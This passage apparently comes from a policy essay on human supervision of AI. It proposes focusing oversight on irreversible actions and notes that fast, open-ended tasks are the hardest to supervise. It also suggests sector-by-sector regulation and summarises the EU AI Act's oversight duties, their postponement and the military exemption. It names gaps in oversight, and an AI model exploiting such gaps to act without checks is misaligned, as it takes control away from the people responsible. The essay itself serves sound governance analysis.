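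Supervision would remove more of the risk if it concentrated on actions that people can't undo, such as signing a contract. Drexler's distinction between strategic and tactical decisions helps here. Strategic decisions are usually few and slow enough for a person to consider, while many fast tactical decisions can happen inside sites with a gatekeeper. The hardest cases are both fast and open-ended, such as defending a network against an attacker who uses AI.

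Industry regulators could introduce this policy one sector at a time, without a treaty. California's regulator already decides where Waymo may carry passengers without a driver, and operators of power grids and chemical plants have to show that their equipment is safe. Each new permission would increase the value available under the policy, giving companies a reason to make more of their work checkable.

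The European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to such a law for general use. It requires human oversight of AI in certain high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, a week before the main group was due to take effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so even a government that accepted the mixed policy for its companies might not apply it to its own army or intelligence services.
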